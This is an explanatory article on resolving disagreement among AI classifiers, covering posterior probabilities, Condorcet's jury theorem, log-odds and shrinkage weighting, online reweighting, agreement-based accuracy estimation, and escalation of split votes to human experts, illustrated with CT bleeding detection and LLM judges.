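# Resolving disagreement among AI classifiers: weighted voting and escalation to human experts in high-stakes decisions

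## Why several classifiers are asked, and what happens when they disagree

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, for example by deciding whether a scan shows bleeding or whether a post breaks the rules. Every classifier makes mistakes, and nobody can tell whether its answer on a new case is one of them. A common remedy is to run several classifiers on the same case and combine their answers. Each classifier on such a panel is called a validator, and its answer is called a vote. When the votes disagree, the system needs a rule for turning them into one decision and another for when to call in a person.

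Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are now often used on such panels to judge other systems' work. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models from three companies scored machine-made diagnoses because human experts could not feasibly score them all. In content moderation, Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes automated systems that flag posts and human reviewers who then rule on them, sometimes at several levels. In the screening programme described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram separately, and a consensus meeting reviews any case that at least one of them rates as suspicious.

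### From three votes to a decision

Suppose a hospital takes a computed tomography (CT) scan of a patient's head to check for bleeding inside the skull. Three classifiers analyze the scan. Two vote "bleeding" and one votes "clear".

How informative that split is depends on how often the validators err and in which direction. A validator's sensitivity is the share of scans with bleeding that it flags, and its specificity is the share of scans without bleeding that it clears. Both figures are conditional on the true answer, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out, but nobody knows that answer when the scan is read. The doctor needs the posterior, which is the probability of bleeding given the votes. It also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all such scans that show bleeding.

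Suppose three validators each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, their errors are independent, and the base rate of bleeding is 5%. Of 1,000 scans, 50 show bleeding and 950 do not. A scan with bleeding gets exactly two votes for bleeding with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%, which makes about 19 scans. A clear scan gets exactly two false alarms with probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6%, which makes about 91 scans. About 19 of the 110 scans with this split therefore show bleeding, a posterior probability of 17%, so a scan is probably clear even when two of the three validators vote for bleeding.

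The same votes imply a different probability of hemorrhage in different parts of the hospital, because the base rate differs. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, use base rates of 5%, 15% and 30%, which are close to those among outpatients, inpatients and emergency patients at their own institution. The posteriors for the three imagined validators at these base rates are as follows.

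| Votes for bleeding | Outpatients (base rate 5%) | Inpatients (15%) | Emergency (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 1.3% | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 17% | 41% | 63% |
| 3 of 3 | 77% | 92% | 96% |

The posterior can serve as the panel's combined score, and the hospital must then decide how to act on it. For example, the system might clear any scan below 1%, raise an alarm on any scan above 90%, and send the rest to a radiologist. Under these invented limits, the two-to-one scan goes to a radiologist in all three departments. A unanimous vote for bleeding triggers an automatic alarm for inpatients and emergency patients, but an outpatient's scan still goes to a radiologist. Sending a case from the panel to a human expert is called escalation. The expert's review and binding decision are called arbitration, and the expert is called the arbiter.

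Fang and colleagues built a system in which five models recheck the output of an existing bleeding detector. The number of models that agree with the detector determines how far the radiologist should rely on its result. The thresholds deliberately differ by result. A "bleeding" result is classed as low-confidence when two or fewer of the five models agree with it, but a "clear" result only when none does. Radiologists read low-confidence cases as they ordinarily would.

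Some panels send their hard cases to another model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge whether an AI reviewer had caught an error planted in a scientific paper. The majority decided, but if the vote was split two to one or confidence was low, the question went to a single model that was given the full paper. They call this step escalation too, though no person is involved.

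### Why accuracy alone misleads

Accuracy, the share of all cases a classifier gets right, is a poor way to grade a validator when the condition is rare. Three imaginary systems reading the earlier 1,000 outpatient scans, 50 of them with bleeding, can illustrate this.

| System | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a miss counts as nine false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every scan clear | 50 | 0 | 95% | 450 |
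| Slow to raise an alarm | 30 | 20 | 95% | 290 |
| Quick to raise an alarm | 5 | 45 | 95% | 90 |

All three classifiers make 50 mistakes, so all three are 95% accurate. But their sensitivities are 0%, 40% and 90%, and the one with 0% is useless because it misses every positive case.

The last column needs a judgement about harm. Van Calster and colleagues base theirs on ovarian tumours, where a common recommendation is to perform the more extensive operation once the probability of cancer reaches 10%. A surgeon who follows it accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a patient who has cancer, and so treats the benefit of that one operation as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. In general, a cut-off at probability t implies that a false alarm does t/(1−t) times the harm of a miss. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range for these tumours between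 5% and 40%, or from nineteen false positives per true positive down to three for every two. No amount of data on the classifier would narrow that range, and Van Calster and colleagues argue that the cut-off has to come from medical reasoning about consequences.

If the hospital adopted the 10% cut-off for bleeding, the outpatient with the two-to-one vote would count as positive because the probability of bleeding is 17%, even though the scan is probably clear. An emergency department patient with a single vote for bleeding would have a probability of 9.7%, just below the cut-off.

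### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking several judges comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form. A group with an odd number of members, to avoid ties, decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong (in the simplest version, all equally so) and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

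If each validator is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three validators, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine.

Adding two validators to a single one changes the outcome only when both vote against the original. They correct a wrong decision when the original is wrong (20%) and both of them are right (64%), which happens in 12.8% of cases. They overturn a correct decision when the original is right (80%) and both of them are wrong (4%), which happens in 3.2% of cases. The difference of 9.6 percentage points is the increase in accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. Later additions help less because fewer decisions are settled by one vote.

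The 89.6% is an average over two very different situations. Three such validators agree on 52% of cases, and when they agree they are right 98.5% of the time. They split on the other 48%, where the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single validator, because two opposing votes cancel out. A system that treats all positive majorities the same ignores this difference.

The theorem depends heavily on each assumption. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, describe it as resting "on a knife's edge", because if voters are even slightly worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each validator is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

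Someone could unknowingly install a validator that is worse than a coin, because when positives are rare, a validator can be very accurate overall and still be worse than a coin on the cases that matter. The conditional version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes such validators by requiring that a judge be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The slow-to-alarm system in the table above fails the requirement for guilty defendants, since its sensitivity is 40%. A panel of three independent validators, each as good as that system, would find only 35% of bleeds, down from 40%. Anyone who checked only overall accuracy would miss this drop, because accuracy would rise from 95% to 96.6%.

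The independence assumption is also conditional on the true answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) formally states that, given the true answer, the probability of any combination of votes is the product of the probabilities of the separate votes. The assumption allows good validators to agree often, because they are usually right, but it requires that once the true answer is fixed, one validator's error gives no information about another's. Keeping the validators from seeing each other's votes does not ensure this, because a blurred scan can mislead all of them at once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that panels of language models fall well short of this independence. The 89.6%, 94.2% and 98.0% figures therefore apply to an ideal panel.

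### Three causes of a split vote

Validators often disagree because at least one has made a mistake, but they can also disagree because the case is ambiguous even to experts, or because they apply different definitions. This distinction comes from research on annotation, which means labelling examples by hand so that AI systems can learn from them. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) takes up an older scheme that traces disagreement to the content, the guidelines or the annotators, and Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort it in much the same way. The scheme also applies fairly well to panels of AI classifiers, and it matters because each cause has a different remedy.

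Disagreement is easiest to resolve when one validator makes a plain error, such as mistaking a speck of calcium for blood when the other two do not. Voting suits this situation, which is the one Condorcet's theorem describes. If the same validator is repeatedly the only one that is wrong, its votes should count for less, or someone should retrain or remove it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, similarly recommend retraining human annotators who depart from their instructions, giving them feedback, and eventually filtering them out.

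In an ambiguous case, the information needed to settle the question is missing. For example, a scan may show a faint smear that experienced radiologists would also disagree about. Asking twenty more validators would only measure the disagreement more precisely. Harvey and colleagues call this "impossibility" and use "ambiguity" for unclear instructions. Their remedy is to reprocess the data or discard the example. A hospital cannot discard a patient's case, but it can repeat the scan or use another kind of imaging. Escalation helps here mainly because an arbiter can order such a test or take responsibility for a judgement call. Having a person look at the same image again may add little.

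Some papers also argue against forcing an answer at all. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that when a language model must put one label on an indeterminate case, it makes a value judgement that people should have made, and the label then looks as if it followed directly from the rules. *From Disagreement to Understanding* goes further and treats such disagreement as evidence of several coexisting readings, which a system should represent rather than resolve. This seems more persuasive for whether a joke is hateful, which may have no single right answer, than for whether there is blood in a patient's skull, which has one even if the image is poor. Condorcet's theorem assumes that a right answer exists, so it does not apply to votes on questions without one.

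Differing definitions are the easiest cause of disagreement to overlook. Suppose the labels used to train one validator counted old blood from an earlier injury as bleeding, while the labels for the other two counted only fresh blood. On a scan with old blood, all three work as intended, and they split two to one. The vote measures which definition is more common on the panel. Adding validators makes the result steadier but not more correct, and escalating the case settles it for only one patient, because the validators will split again on the next scan with old blood. Someone has to decide once whether old blood counts, write the decision down, and make every validator follow it. Harvey and colleagues similarly advise annotation projects to improve their instructions or refine their categories.

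All of these look the same in the vote count, and the checks for telling them apart take extra work and are imperfect. One check is to run the same validator on the same case again. Harvey and colleagues report that researchers expect such repeat tests to help separate random error from disagreement with a stable source, though there is no agreed way to carry them out. If the vote changes, the disagreement was probably random error. If it stays the same, the validator may be applying a different definition or consistently making the same mistake. Another check is to show the case to several experts who have not seen the votes. If they also disagree, the case is probably ambiguous. Neither check helps with a panel that never splits. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way. Similarly, three validators that share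 a wrong definition will vote unanimously, and a rule that escalates only split votes will miss the error.

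## Setting weights from measured accuracy

A plain majority vote gives the same weight to a validator that is right 90% of the time as to one that is right 70% of the time. If a hospital has measured each validator's accuracy on scans with known answers, it can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much each vote should count.

### From Bayes' rule to a weight

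The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 5% probability of bleeding corresponds to odds of 1/19. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the scan shows bleeding divided by its probability if the scan is clear.

A validator that is right with probability p, whatever the true answer, votes "bleeding" on a share p of the scans with bleeding and a share 1−p of the clear ones. Its vote for "bleeding" therefore multiplies the odds of bleeding by p/(1−p), and its vote for "clear" divides them by the same number. For a validator that is 80% accurate, that number is 4. If the validators' errors are independent given the true answer, these factors multiply. A two-to-one vote for bleeding among validators that are 80% accurate turns the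 outpatient's odds of 1/19 into 1/19 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 4/19. This is a posterior probability of 17%, the same figure that counting scans gave earlier.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + total weight of the votes for bleeding − total weight of the votes for "clear"

Log-odds weighting gives each validator a weight of log(p/(1−p)), where p is its probability of being correct. When the two possible answers are equally likely at the outset and both kinds of error are equally serious, choosing the answer with the greater total weight is right at least as often as any other way of combining the same independent votes. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the rule for groups whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to find the right course of action, such as a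 firm's department heads. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, trace it to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 work on hypothesis testing.

| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weight (natural logarithm) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.60 |

A validator with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin flip, gets zero weight. One at 99% gets about twice the weight of one at 90%, because it errs a tenth as often. Below 50% the weight turns negative, so the formula counts the vote in reverse. That makes sense for a validator that is reliably wrong, but it is risky when someone may be manipulating the panel. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* that a malicious source could then sway the decision towards the wrong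 answer by reporting correctly. They recommend ignoring such sources.

### A panel with one strong member

Suppose one validator is 90% accurate and four others are 70% accurate, all with independent errors, and the two answers are equally likely. The table sorts all cases by how many of the four disagree with the best validator.

| Weaker validators opposing the best | Best is right | Best is wrong |
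|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.7% of cases | 2.4% |
| Three | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| Two or fewer | 82.5% | 3.5% |

An unweighted majority overrules the best validator in the first two rows. It is right in 2.4 + 4.1 + 82.5 = 89.0% of cases, compared with 90% for the best validator alone. It does worse because of the middle row, where three weaker validators outvote the best one but are wrong more often than it is.

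Log-odds weights correct this by giving the best validator a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.85. When one other validator agrees with it and three disagree, its side wins by 3.04 to 2.54. When all four disagree, they outvote it by 3.39 to 2.20. With these weights, the panel is right in 2.4 + 6.8 + 82.5 = 91.7% of cases.

The decisions stay the same as long as the best validator's weight is more than two and less than four times that of each other validator, which corresponds to an accuracy between 84.5% and 96.7% for the best validator. Below that range the optimal rule is a plain majority vote, and above it the best validator should decide alone. Ai and colleagues prove more generally that the weighted panel beats its best member unless that member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined.

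### More than two possible answers

Many panels choose among several labels, such as the type of a tumour or the family of a computer virus. Ai and colleagues show that with K possible answers, the optimal weight for a validator is log[p(K−1)/(1−p)], where p is the probability that it picks the true answer. If the validator spreads its errors evenly, it picks any particular wrong answer with probability (1−p)/(K−1). Dividing p by this probability gives the likelihood ratio, and the weight is the log of that ratio. A validator that guesses at random is right 1/K of the time and gets zero weight.

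More possible answers also make the weights more equal. With ten answers, the weights for 90% and 70% accuracy are 4.39 and 3.04, so two 70% validators that agree can outvote a 90% validator, which they could not do with only two answers. Agreement is better evidence with ten answers because independent validators rarely choose the same wrong answer when there are nine.

Setting weights from accuracy relies partly on the assumption that errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers. Ai and colleagues enforce this by shuffling the labels at random, so that answer "A" means something different on each question. Shuffling suits multiple-choice questions, where the letters are arbitrary. But a tumour classifier may repeatedly confuse two particular types, and a hospital that knows this would do better to record how often the classifier mistakes each type for each of the others. That takes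 many more labelled cases, since ten types produce ninety possible confusions.

### The score needed for a decision

Bleeding is rarer than no bleeding, and missing it is worse than a false alarm, so the side with more weight should not always win. These facts change the score the panel needs before the hospital acts, but not the weights. The score is the weight of the votes for bleeding minus the weight of the votes against. Berend and Kontorovich call the extension to unequal base rates straightforward and regard only the independence assumption as truly restrictive.

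If the hospital acts once the posterior reaches a cut-off t, and the base rate is b, the required score is

log(t/(1−t)) − log(b/(1−b)).

The first term depends on the harm ratio t/(1−t) introduced earlier, and the second depends on the base rate. The required scores for the three hospital departments in the earlier example are as follows.

| Act when the probability of bleeding reaches | Outpatients (base rate 5%) | Inpatients (15%) | Emergency (30%) |
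|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | −0.46 | −1.35 |
| 50% | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 5.14 | 3.93 | 3.04 |

Three validators that are each 80% accurate can produce only four scores: −4.16, −1.39, 1.39 and 4.16. These lead to the same decisions as the earlier table of posteriors. In the emergency department, for example, a single vote for bleeding scores −1.39, just below the −1.35 needed at the 10% cut-off.

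The hospital can therefore use one set of measured accuracies in several departments, provided the validators err at the same rates in each. When the base rate or the harm from each kind of error changes, the hospital only has to move the threshold. It could not reuse the accuracies if, for example, emergency scans were blurrier, because the validators would then err at different rates there.

### Validators with unequal error rates

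So far, each validator has been equally accurate on scans with and without bleeding. A real validator's sensitivity usually differs from its specificity, and it then needs two weights, one for each way it can vote. A vote for bleeding adds log[sensitivity/(1−specificity)] to the score, and a vote for "clear" subtracts log[specificity/(1−sensitivity)].

The earlier accuracy table includes an imaginary system that is slow to raise an alarm, with a sensitivity of 40%, and a quick one, with a sensitivity of 90%. A vote for bleeding from either system multiplies the odds of a bleed by 19. A "clear" vote from the quick system divides the odds by 9.5, but one from the slow system divides them by only 1.6, because the slow system also votes "clear" on most bleeds.

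A majority vote wastes the information in the slow system's alarms, which is why it backfired on a panel of three such systems. Suppose one of the three votes for bleeding and two vote "clear". For an outpatient, the odds of bleeding become 1/19 × 19 ÷ 1.6 ÷ 1.6, which gives a posterior probability of 27%. This is above the 10% cut-off, so a single vote for bleeding should raise the alarm. This rule finds 78% of bleeds instead of 35%, but it raises about 59 false alarms per 950 clear scans instead of about one.

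### Fourteen language models and a four-vote veto

Language models that check other models' work tend to make one kind of error much more often than the other. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, using 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the programs, and all fourteen then judged every piece as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the models' judgments were compared with these labels.

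Most validators accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy did not reveal this weakness, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

If every validator correctly labels 96% of valid feedback and 25% of invalid feedback, the two-weight formula gives an "invalid" vote a weight of 1.83, because that vote is 0.25/0.04 = 6.25 times as probable when the feedback is invalid as when it is valid. A "valid" vote is 0.96/0.75 = 1.28 times as probable when the feedback is valid, so its weight is 0.25. One "invalid" vote therefore outweighs about seven "valid" ones. If the votes are independent, the base rate of 7.5% leads to these posteriors.

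| "Invalid" votes out of 14 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the feedback is invalid | 0.3% | 2% | 14% | 57% | 91% |

Three votes out of 14 are enough to make rejection the better choice. The validators in this calculation are all alike, so weighting one above another would not help, and the whole improvement over a majority vote comes from moving the threshold.

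Some models are more lopsided than others. A validator that objects more often catches more errors, but each of its objections is weaker evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any model, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. Its "invalid" vote multiplies the odds that the feedback is invalid by 3.3, about half as much as the typical validator's.

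Jain and colleagues tested several voting rules for estimating each model's precision, the share of its feedback that is valid. One rule, the "minority veto," rejects feedback once a set number of validators call it invalid. They scored each rule by its largest error in estimating precision across the six models.

| Method | Largest error in estimated precision |
|---|---|
| Worst single validator | 17.6 percentage points |
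| Simple majority, before repair of missing outputs | 14.8 |
| Simple majority, after repair | 4.8 |
| Four-vote veto, after repair | 2.8 |
| Regression correction, five models labelled by hand | 1.2 |

Before the repair, 9.7% of judgements were missing or unusable, often because a validator had garbled the required format. Matching near-identical labels and text cut this to 3.5%. The majority rule required eight "valid" votes, so a missing vote counted against the feedback. The repair made little difference to the veto, which counts only actual objections.

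The regression correction does not decide individual cases at all. It starts from the fact that a validator's acceptance rate mixes right and wrong acceptances:

share accepted = precision × share of valid feedback accepted + (1 − precision) × share of invalid feedback accepted

If 92.5% of a model's feedback is valid, a validator that accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback will accept 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75 = 94.4% of it. Anyone who knows the validator's two rates can calculate the 92.5% from the 94.4%. The regression does this for all fourteen models and all fourteen validators at once, using the hand-labelled feedback to estimate the validators' rates. Without any labelled feedback, its largest error was 15.8 points. With labelled feedback for one model it matched the best veto, and with two or more it did better. The comparison somewhat favours the regression,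 however, because its 1.2 is an average over models held out one at a time, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst result among six.

The success of the four-vote veto in estimating precision does not confirm the derived threshold of three, even roughly, because that threshold minimizes wrong decisions about individual pieces of feedback. An estimate of precision can be nearly right even when many of those decisions are wrong, because wrongful rejections cancel out wrongful acceptances.

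That seems to have happened here. The four-vote veto accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback. At these rates, if 75 of 1,000 pieces were invalid, the veto would reject about 23 invalid pieces and 42 valid ones. It would estimate precision at 93.5%, one point above the true 92.5%. But almost two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes, and it would make about 93 wrong decisions, compared with 75 if every piece were accepted. The veto is accurate enough for a developer comparing models, but not for a teacher deciding which feedback to show a student.

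Fourteen validators with independent errors would have done far better. If each accepted 96% of valid feedback and caught 25% of invalid feedback, a four-vote veto would catch 48% of the invalid feedback and wrongly reject only 0.2% of the valid feedback. The real validators all missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, whereas with independent errors all fourteen would miss only about 2%. Adjusting the weights for such correlation is a separate problem.

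### Records of only a few cases

The formulas treat accuracy as known, but a hospital can only estimate it from a record, such as 17 right answers out of 20. Using the observed share as the accuracy fails when the record is perfect. A validator that is right on all of its first ten cases has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, so it overrules any number of validators with imperfect records. If two validators with perfect records disagree, the formula gives no answer. Perfect short records are common. A validator with a true accuracy of 80% gets ten out of ten about 11% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 90% does so about 35% of the time.

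The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards a cautious starting point and lets go as evidence accumulates. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, derive the weight

log[(α + k)/(β + m − k)]

for a validator with k right answers out of m. The numbers α and β act like imaginary right and wrong answers added to the record in advance. Setting both to 1 amounts to treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely at first.

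| Record | Weight without shrinkage | Weight with α = β = 1 | Accuracy this weight implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 0.69 | 67% |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 2.40 | 92% |
| 100 of 100 | infinite | 4.62 | 99% |

A hospital that has seen similar validators reach about 80% accuracy could start from α = 8 and β = 2 instead. The rule is the best possible on average if the true accuracies follow the assumed starting distribution.

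A cruder option for very short records is to set the weight to the observed accuracy minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it underrates very good validators. In the panel with one strong member, the strong validator gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.2 each, so the vote is tied when three weaker validators disagree with the strong one and a fourth weaker one.

Berend and Kontorovich compared these rules in simulations with panels of five, and found that the number of labelled cases needed to make the plain log-odds weight worthwhile depended on the panel. In one setting, they chose accuracies that made the crude rule look as bad as possible. Shrinkage did best with very few cases, and the plain weight overtook both alternatives at about 13 cases per validator. In the other, they drew each accuracy at random between 0% and 100%. Shrinkage did best throughout, and the plain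 weight needed about 60 cases to pass even the crude rule. Neither setting looks much like a real panel. The second made half the validators worse than chance, and its accuracies followed exactly the distribution that the shrinkage rule assumed. Still, shrinkage loses little accuracy when records are long and prevents severe errors when they are short, so there is little reason to leave it out.

The mathematical guarantees require far more data than the simulations suggest is necessary. One theorem limits the chance that the panel makes a confident error because of an unrepresentative record. To lower that limit to 10% for a panel of five validators, each would need about 2,500 labelled cases, and the panel would have to be stronger than most of its size.

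Estimation errors are often harmless, because a weight can change somewhat without changing any decision. Bai, Wang and colleagues show that as an estimate moves further from the truth, the panel's accuracy changes in steps and stays constant between them. They also prove that if the estimates are right on average, the panel's calculated accuracy is too, and the loss from not knowing the true accuracies has an upper limit. For the panel with one strong member, that limit is 3.9 percentage points if every true accuracy is within five points of its estimate.

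Estimates are "right on average" if, for example, the true accuracies of all validators with an estimate of 90% average 90%. Shrunken estimates have this property if the starting distribution is right. Raw records do not, because validators who score ten out of ten are not all perfect.

Bai, Wang and colleagues also suggest that overestimating a validator does more harm than underestimating it, and advise erring on the low side. They make the point tentatively, based on a numerical example with four sources. In the panel with one strong member, underestimating does more harm. Overestimating the best validator makes it decide alone and loses 1.7 points, while underestimating it returns the panel to a plain majority vote and loses 2.7. The advice seems to depend too much on the panel to serve as a general rule.

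Two-sided weights need even more data, because sensitivity can only be measured on positive cases. At a base rate of 5%, 200 labelled scans contain about ten with bleeding. A validator that catches nine of those ten could plausibly have a true sensitivity from 56% to nearly 100%. The hospital can deliberately label extra scans with bleeding, which does not distort sensitivity or specificity as long as those scans show typical bleeds. It can also shrink the sensitivity and specificity estimates separately. Some methods avoid labelling and estimate accuracy from how often the validators agree.

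### Records that go out of date

A validator's accuracy can change when its maker updates it or when the hospital buys a new scanner. A long record then becomes misleading, because hundreds of old successes hide a recent decline.

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes a rule that adjusts the weights as true answers become known and makes no assumption about how the cases arise. Every validator starts with a weight of 1, and the panel chooses the answer with the larger total weight. If that answer turns out to be wrong, the rule multiplies the weight of every validator that voted for it by a fixed number β below 1, such as one half.

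This rule limits how many errors the panel can make relative to its best validator. Whenever a panel of five errs, validators with at least half of the total weight were wrong. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M panel errors the total is at most 5 × (3/4)^M. A validator that has made m errors still has a weight of at least (1/2)^m, which cannot exceed the total, so M is at most about 2.4m + 5.6. If the best validator makes 10 errors, the panel makes no more than 29, even if someone chose the cases to cause as many panel errors as possible.

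This guarantee limits how much worse than its best member the panel can be, whereas log-odds weights are meant to make the panel better than its best member. Suppose the rule updates the weights after every case, which preserves the guarantee. After 100 cases, the validator at 90% has made about 10 errors and each one at 70% about 30. With β at one half, the best validator now weighs about a million times as much as any other, so its vote alone determines the result and the panel is right 90% of the time instead of 91.7%. A β of 0.95 reduces the weights more slowly and gives a ratio of 2.8 after 100 cases, which happens to produce the optimal decisions. After 200 cases, however, the ratio is 7.8 and the best validator's vote again determines the result alone.

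The same runaway weights cause problems when validators' accuracy drifts. If the most accurate validator deteriorates and a weak one improves, the improved validator may have little influence until the other has made many mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore offer a version that keeps every weight at or above a set minimum. If the cases divide into stretches with a different best validator in each, the panel's total errors are at most a constant multiple of the best validators' errors in their own stretches plus a modest allowance for each stretch. The panel does not need to know when the changes happen.

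Another option is to keep the log-odds weights but count old cases less. If the hospital multiplies the counts of right and wrong answers in each record by 0.99 after every new case, the record behaves as though it covered about the last 100 cases. This preserves the benefit of pooling votes but brings back the small-sample problem, because at a base rate of 5%, 100 cases contain only about five bleeds. Unless the hospital labels more positive cases, it has to choose between reacting quickly and measuring sensitivity well.

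Either approach needs a steady supply of ordinary cases whose true answers are known. Accuracy measured only on escalated cases would be misleading, because those are the cases the validators disagreed on.

### When equal weights do as well

Ai and colleagues prove that equal weights are optimal when all validators are equally accurate. This case includes the common practice of asking one model the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer.

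Simple majority can be optimal even when the validators' accuracies differ. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the exact condition under which it coincides with the log-odds rule. For an odd panel choosing between two answers, the two rules coincide when the weakest possible majority outweighs the strongest possible minority. In a panel of three, this means comparing the best validator with the other two together. If those two are each 80% accurate, the best must be more than 94.1% accurate for weighting to change any decision. If they are each 70% accurate, the threshold is 84.5%.

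Panels of leading language models often pass this test, because the models perform about equally well. In *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models*, Bai, Jelodar and colleagues (2026) had models sort malicious programs into ten families and checked the results on 200 programs labelled by human experts. The three models they kept for the vote were 67.5%, 69.5% and 71.0% accurate. Weighted votes got 73.5% right and equal votes 74.0%, a difference of one program, even though they had set the weights on the same 200 programs, which should have favoured weighting. With three models this close, any two that agree outvote the third under either rule, so the weights can change the result only when all three give different answers.

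Weighting is most worthwhile when one validator is clearly better than the rest and enough labelled cases exist to show it. When the validators are similar or have very few labelled cases, equal votes are a reasonable default. The threshold still needs to be set, because a majority rule can do badly even with identical validators if positives are rare or if the false positive and false negative rates are far apart.

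## Estimating accuracy when the right answers are unknown

Labelled cases are scarce because someone has to establish the true answer to each one. A hospital may have thousands of scans that its validators have voted on and only a few dozen that an expert has checked. The votes alone still contain information about accuracy, because validators that are usually right tend to agree with one another, while one that often errs tends to disagree with the rest.

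### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose two validators are right with probabilities p and q, whatever the true answer, and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is pq + (1−p)(1−q). It follows that

agreement rate − disagreement rate = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The quantity 2p − 1 is a validator's edge over a coin: 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect validator.

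A single pair gives one equation with two unknowns, which can't be solved, but three validators form three pairs and give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose A and B agree on 77% of scans, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third cancels the edges of B and C and leaves the square of A's edge, 0.54 × 0.36 ÷ 0.24 = 0.81. A's edge is therefore 0.9 and its accuracy 95%. The same steps give accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C, without anyone reviewing the scans.

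However, the square root could also be −0.9. Validators with accuracies of 5%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so yes-or-no questions require the assumption that most validators are right more than half the time. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that this assumption is unnecessary in principle when there are three or more possible answers, the validators err independently, and at least three of them do better or worse than random guessing. This is because the rate at which three validators agree then distinguishes a good panel from a bad one.

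If sensitivity and specificity differ, a similar calculation works with covariance, a measure of how far two validators' votes move together beyond what their separate voting habits would produce. *StackingNet* gives a formula in which the covariance is proportional to the product of the two validators' edges, with accuracy now meaning the average of sensitivity and specificity. The covariance shrinks when one answer is rare, which makes it harder to tell from noise. At a base rate of 5%, it is 19% as large as when both answers are equally common.

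### The Dawid–Skene method

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) presented it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often the people who compile patient records make errors when the patient's true response is unknown. The method alternates between using provisional labels to estimate each person's error rate and using those error rates to improve the labels.

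The counts below illustrate one round with the three validators above. They are what 1,000 scans would give if half showed bleeding and the validators' true accuracies were 95%, 80% and 70%. The method starts with only the first two columns.

| Votes | Scans | Probability that the majority is right, after one round |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 535 | 99.5% |
| A against B and C | 85 | 64% |
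| B against A and C | 145 | 86% |
| C against A and B | 235 | 95% |

1. Guess the labels by majority vote.
2. Grade each validator against the guesses. A is in the minority on 85 scans, so its estimated accuracy is 91.5%. B gets 85.5% and C 76.5%.
3. Use these accuracies to work out how probable each label is. The log-odds weights are 2.38 for A, 1.77 for B and 1.18 for C. When A stands alone, the other two outweigh it by 0.58, so the majority is right with a probability of 64%. The third column shows the results.
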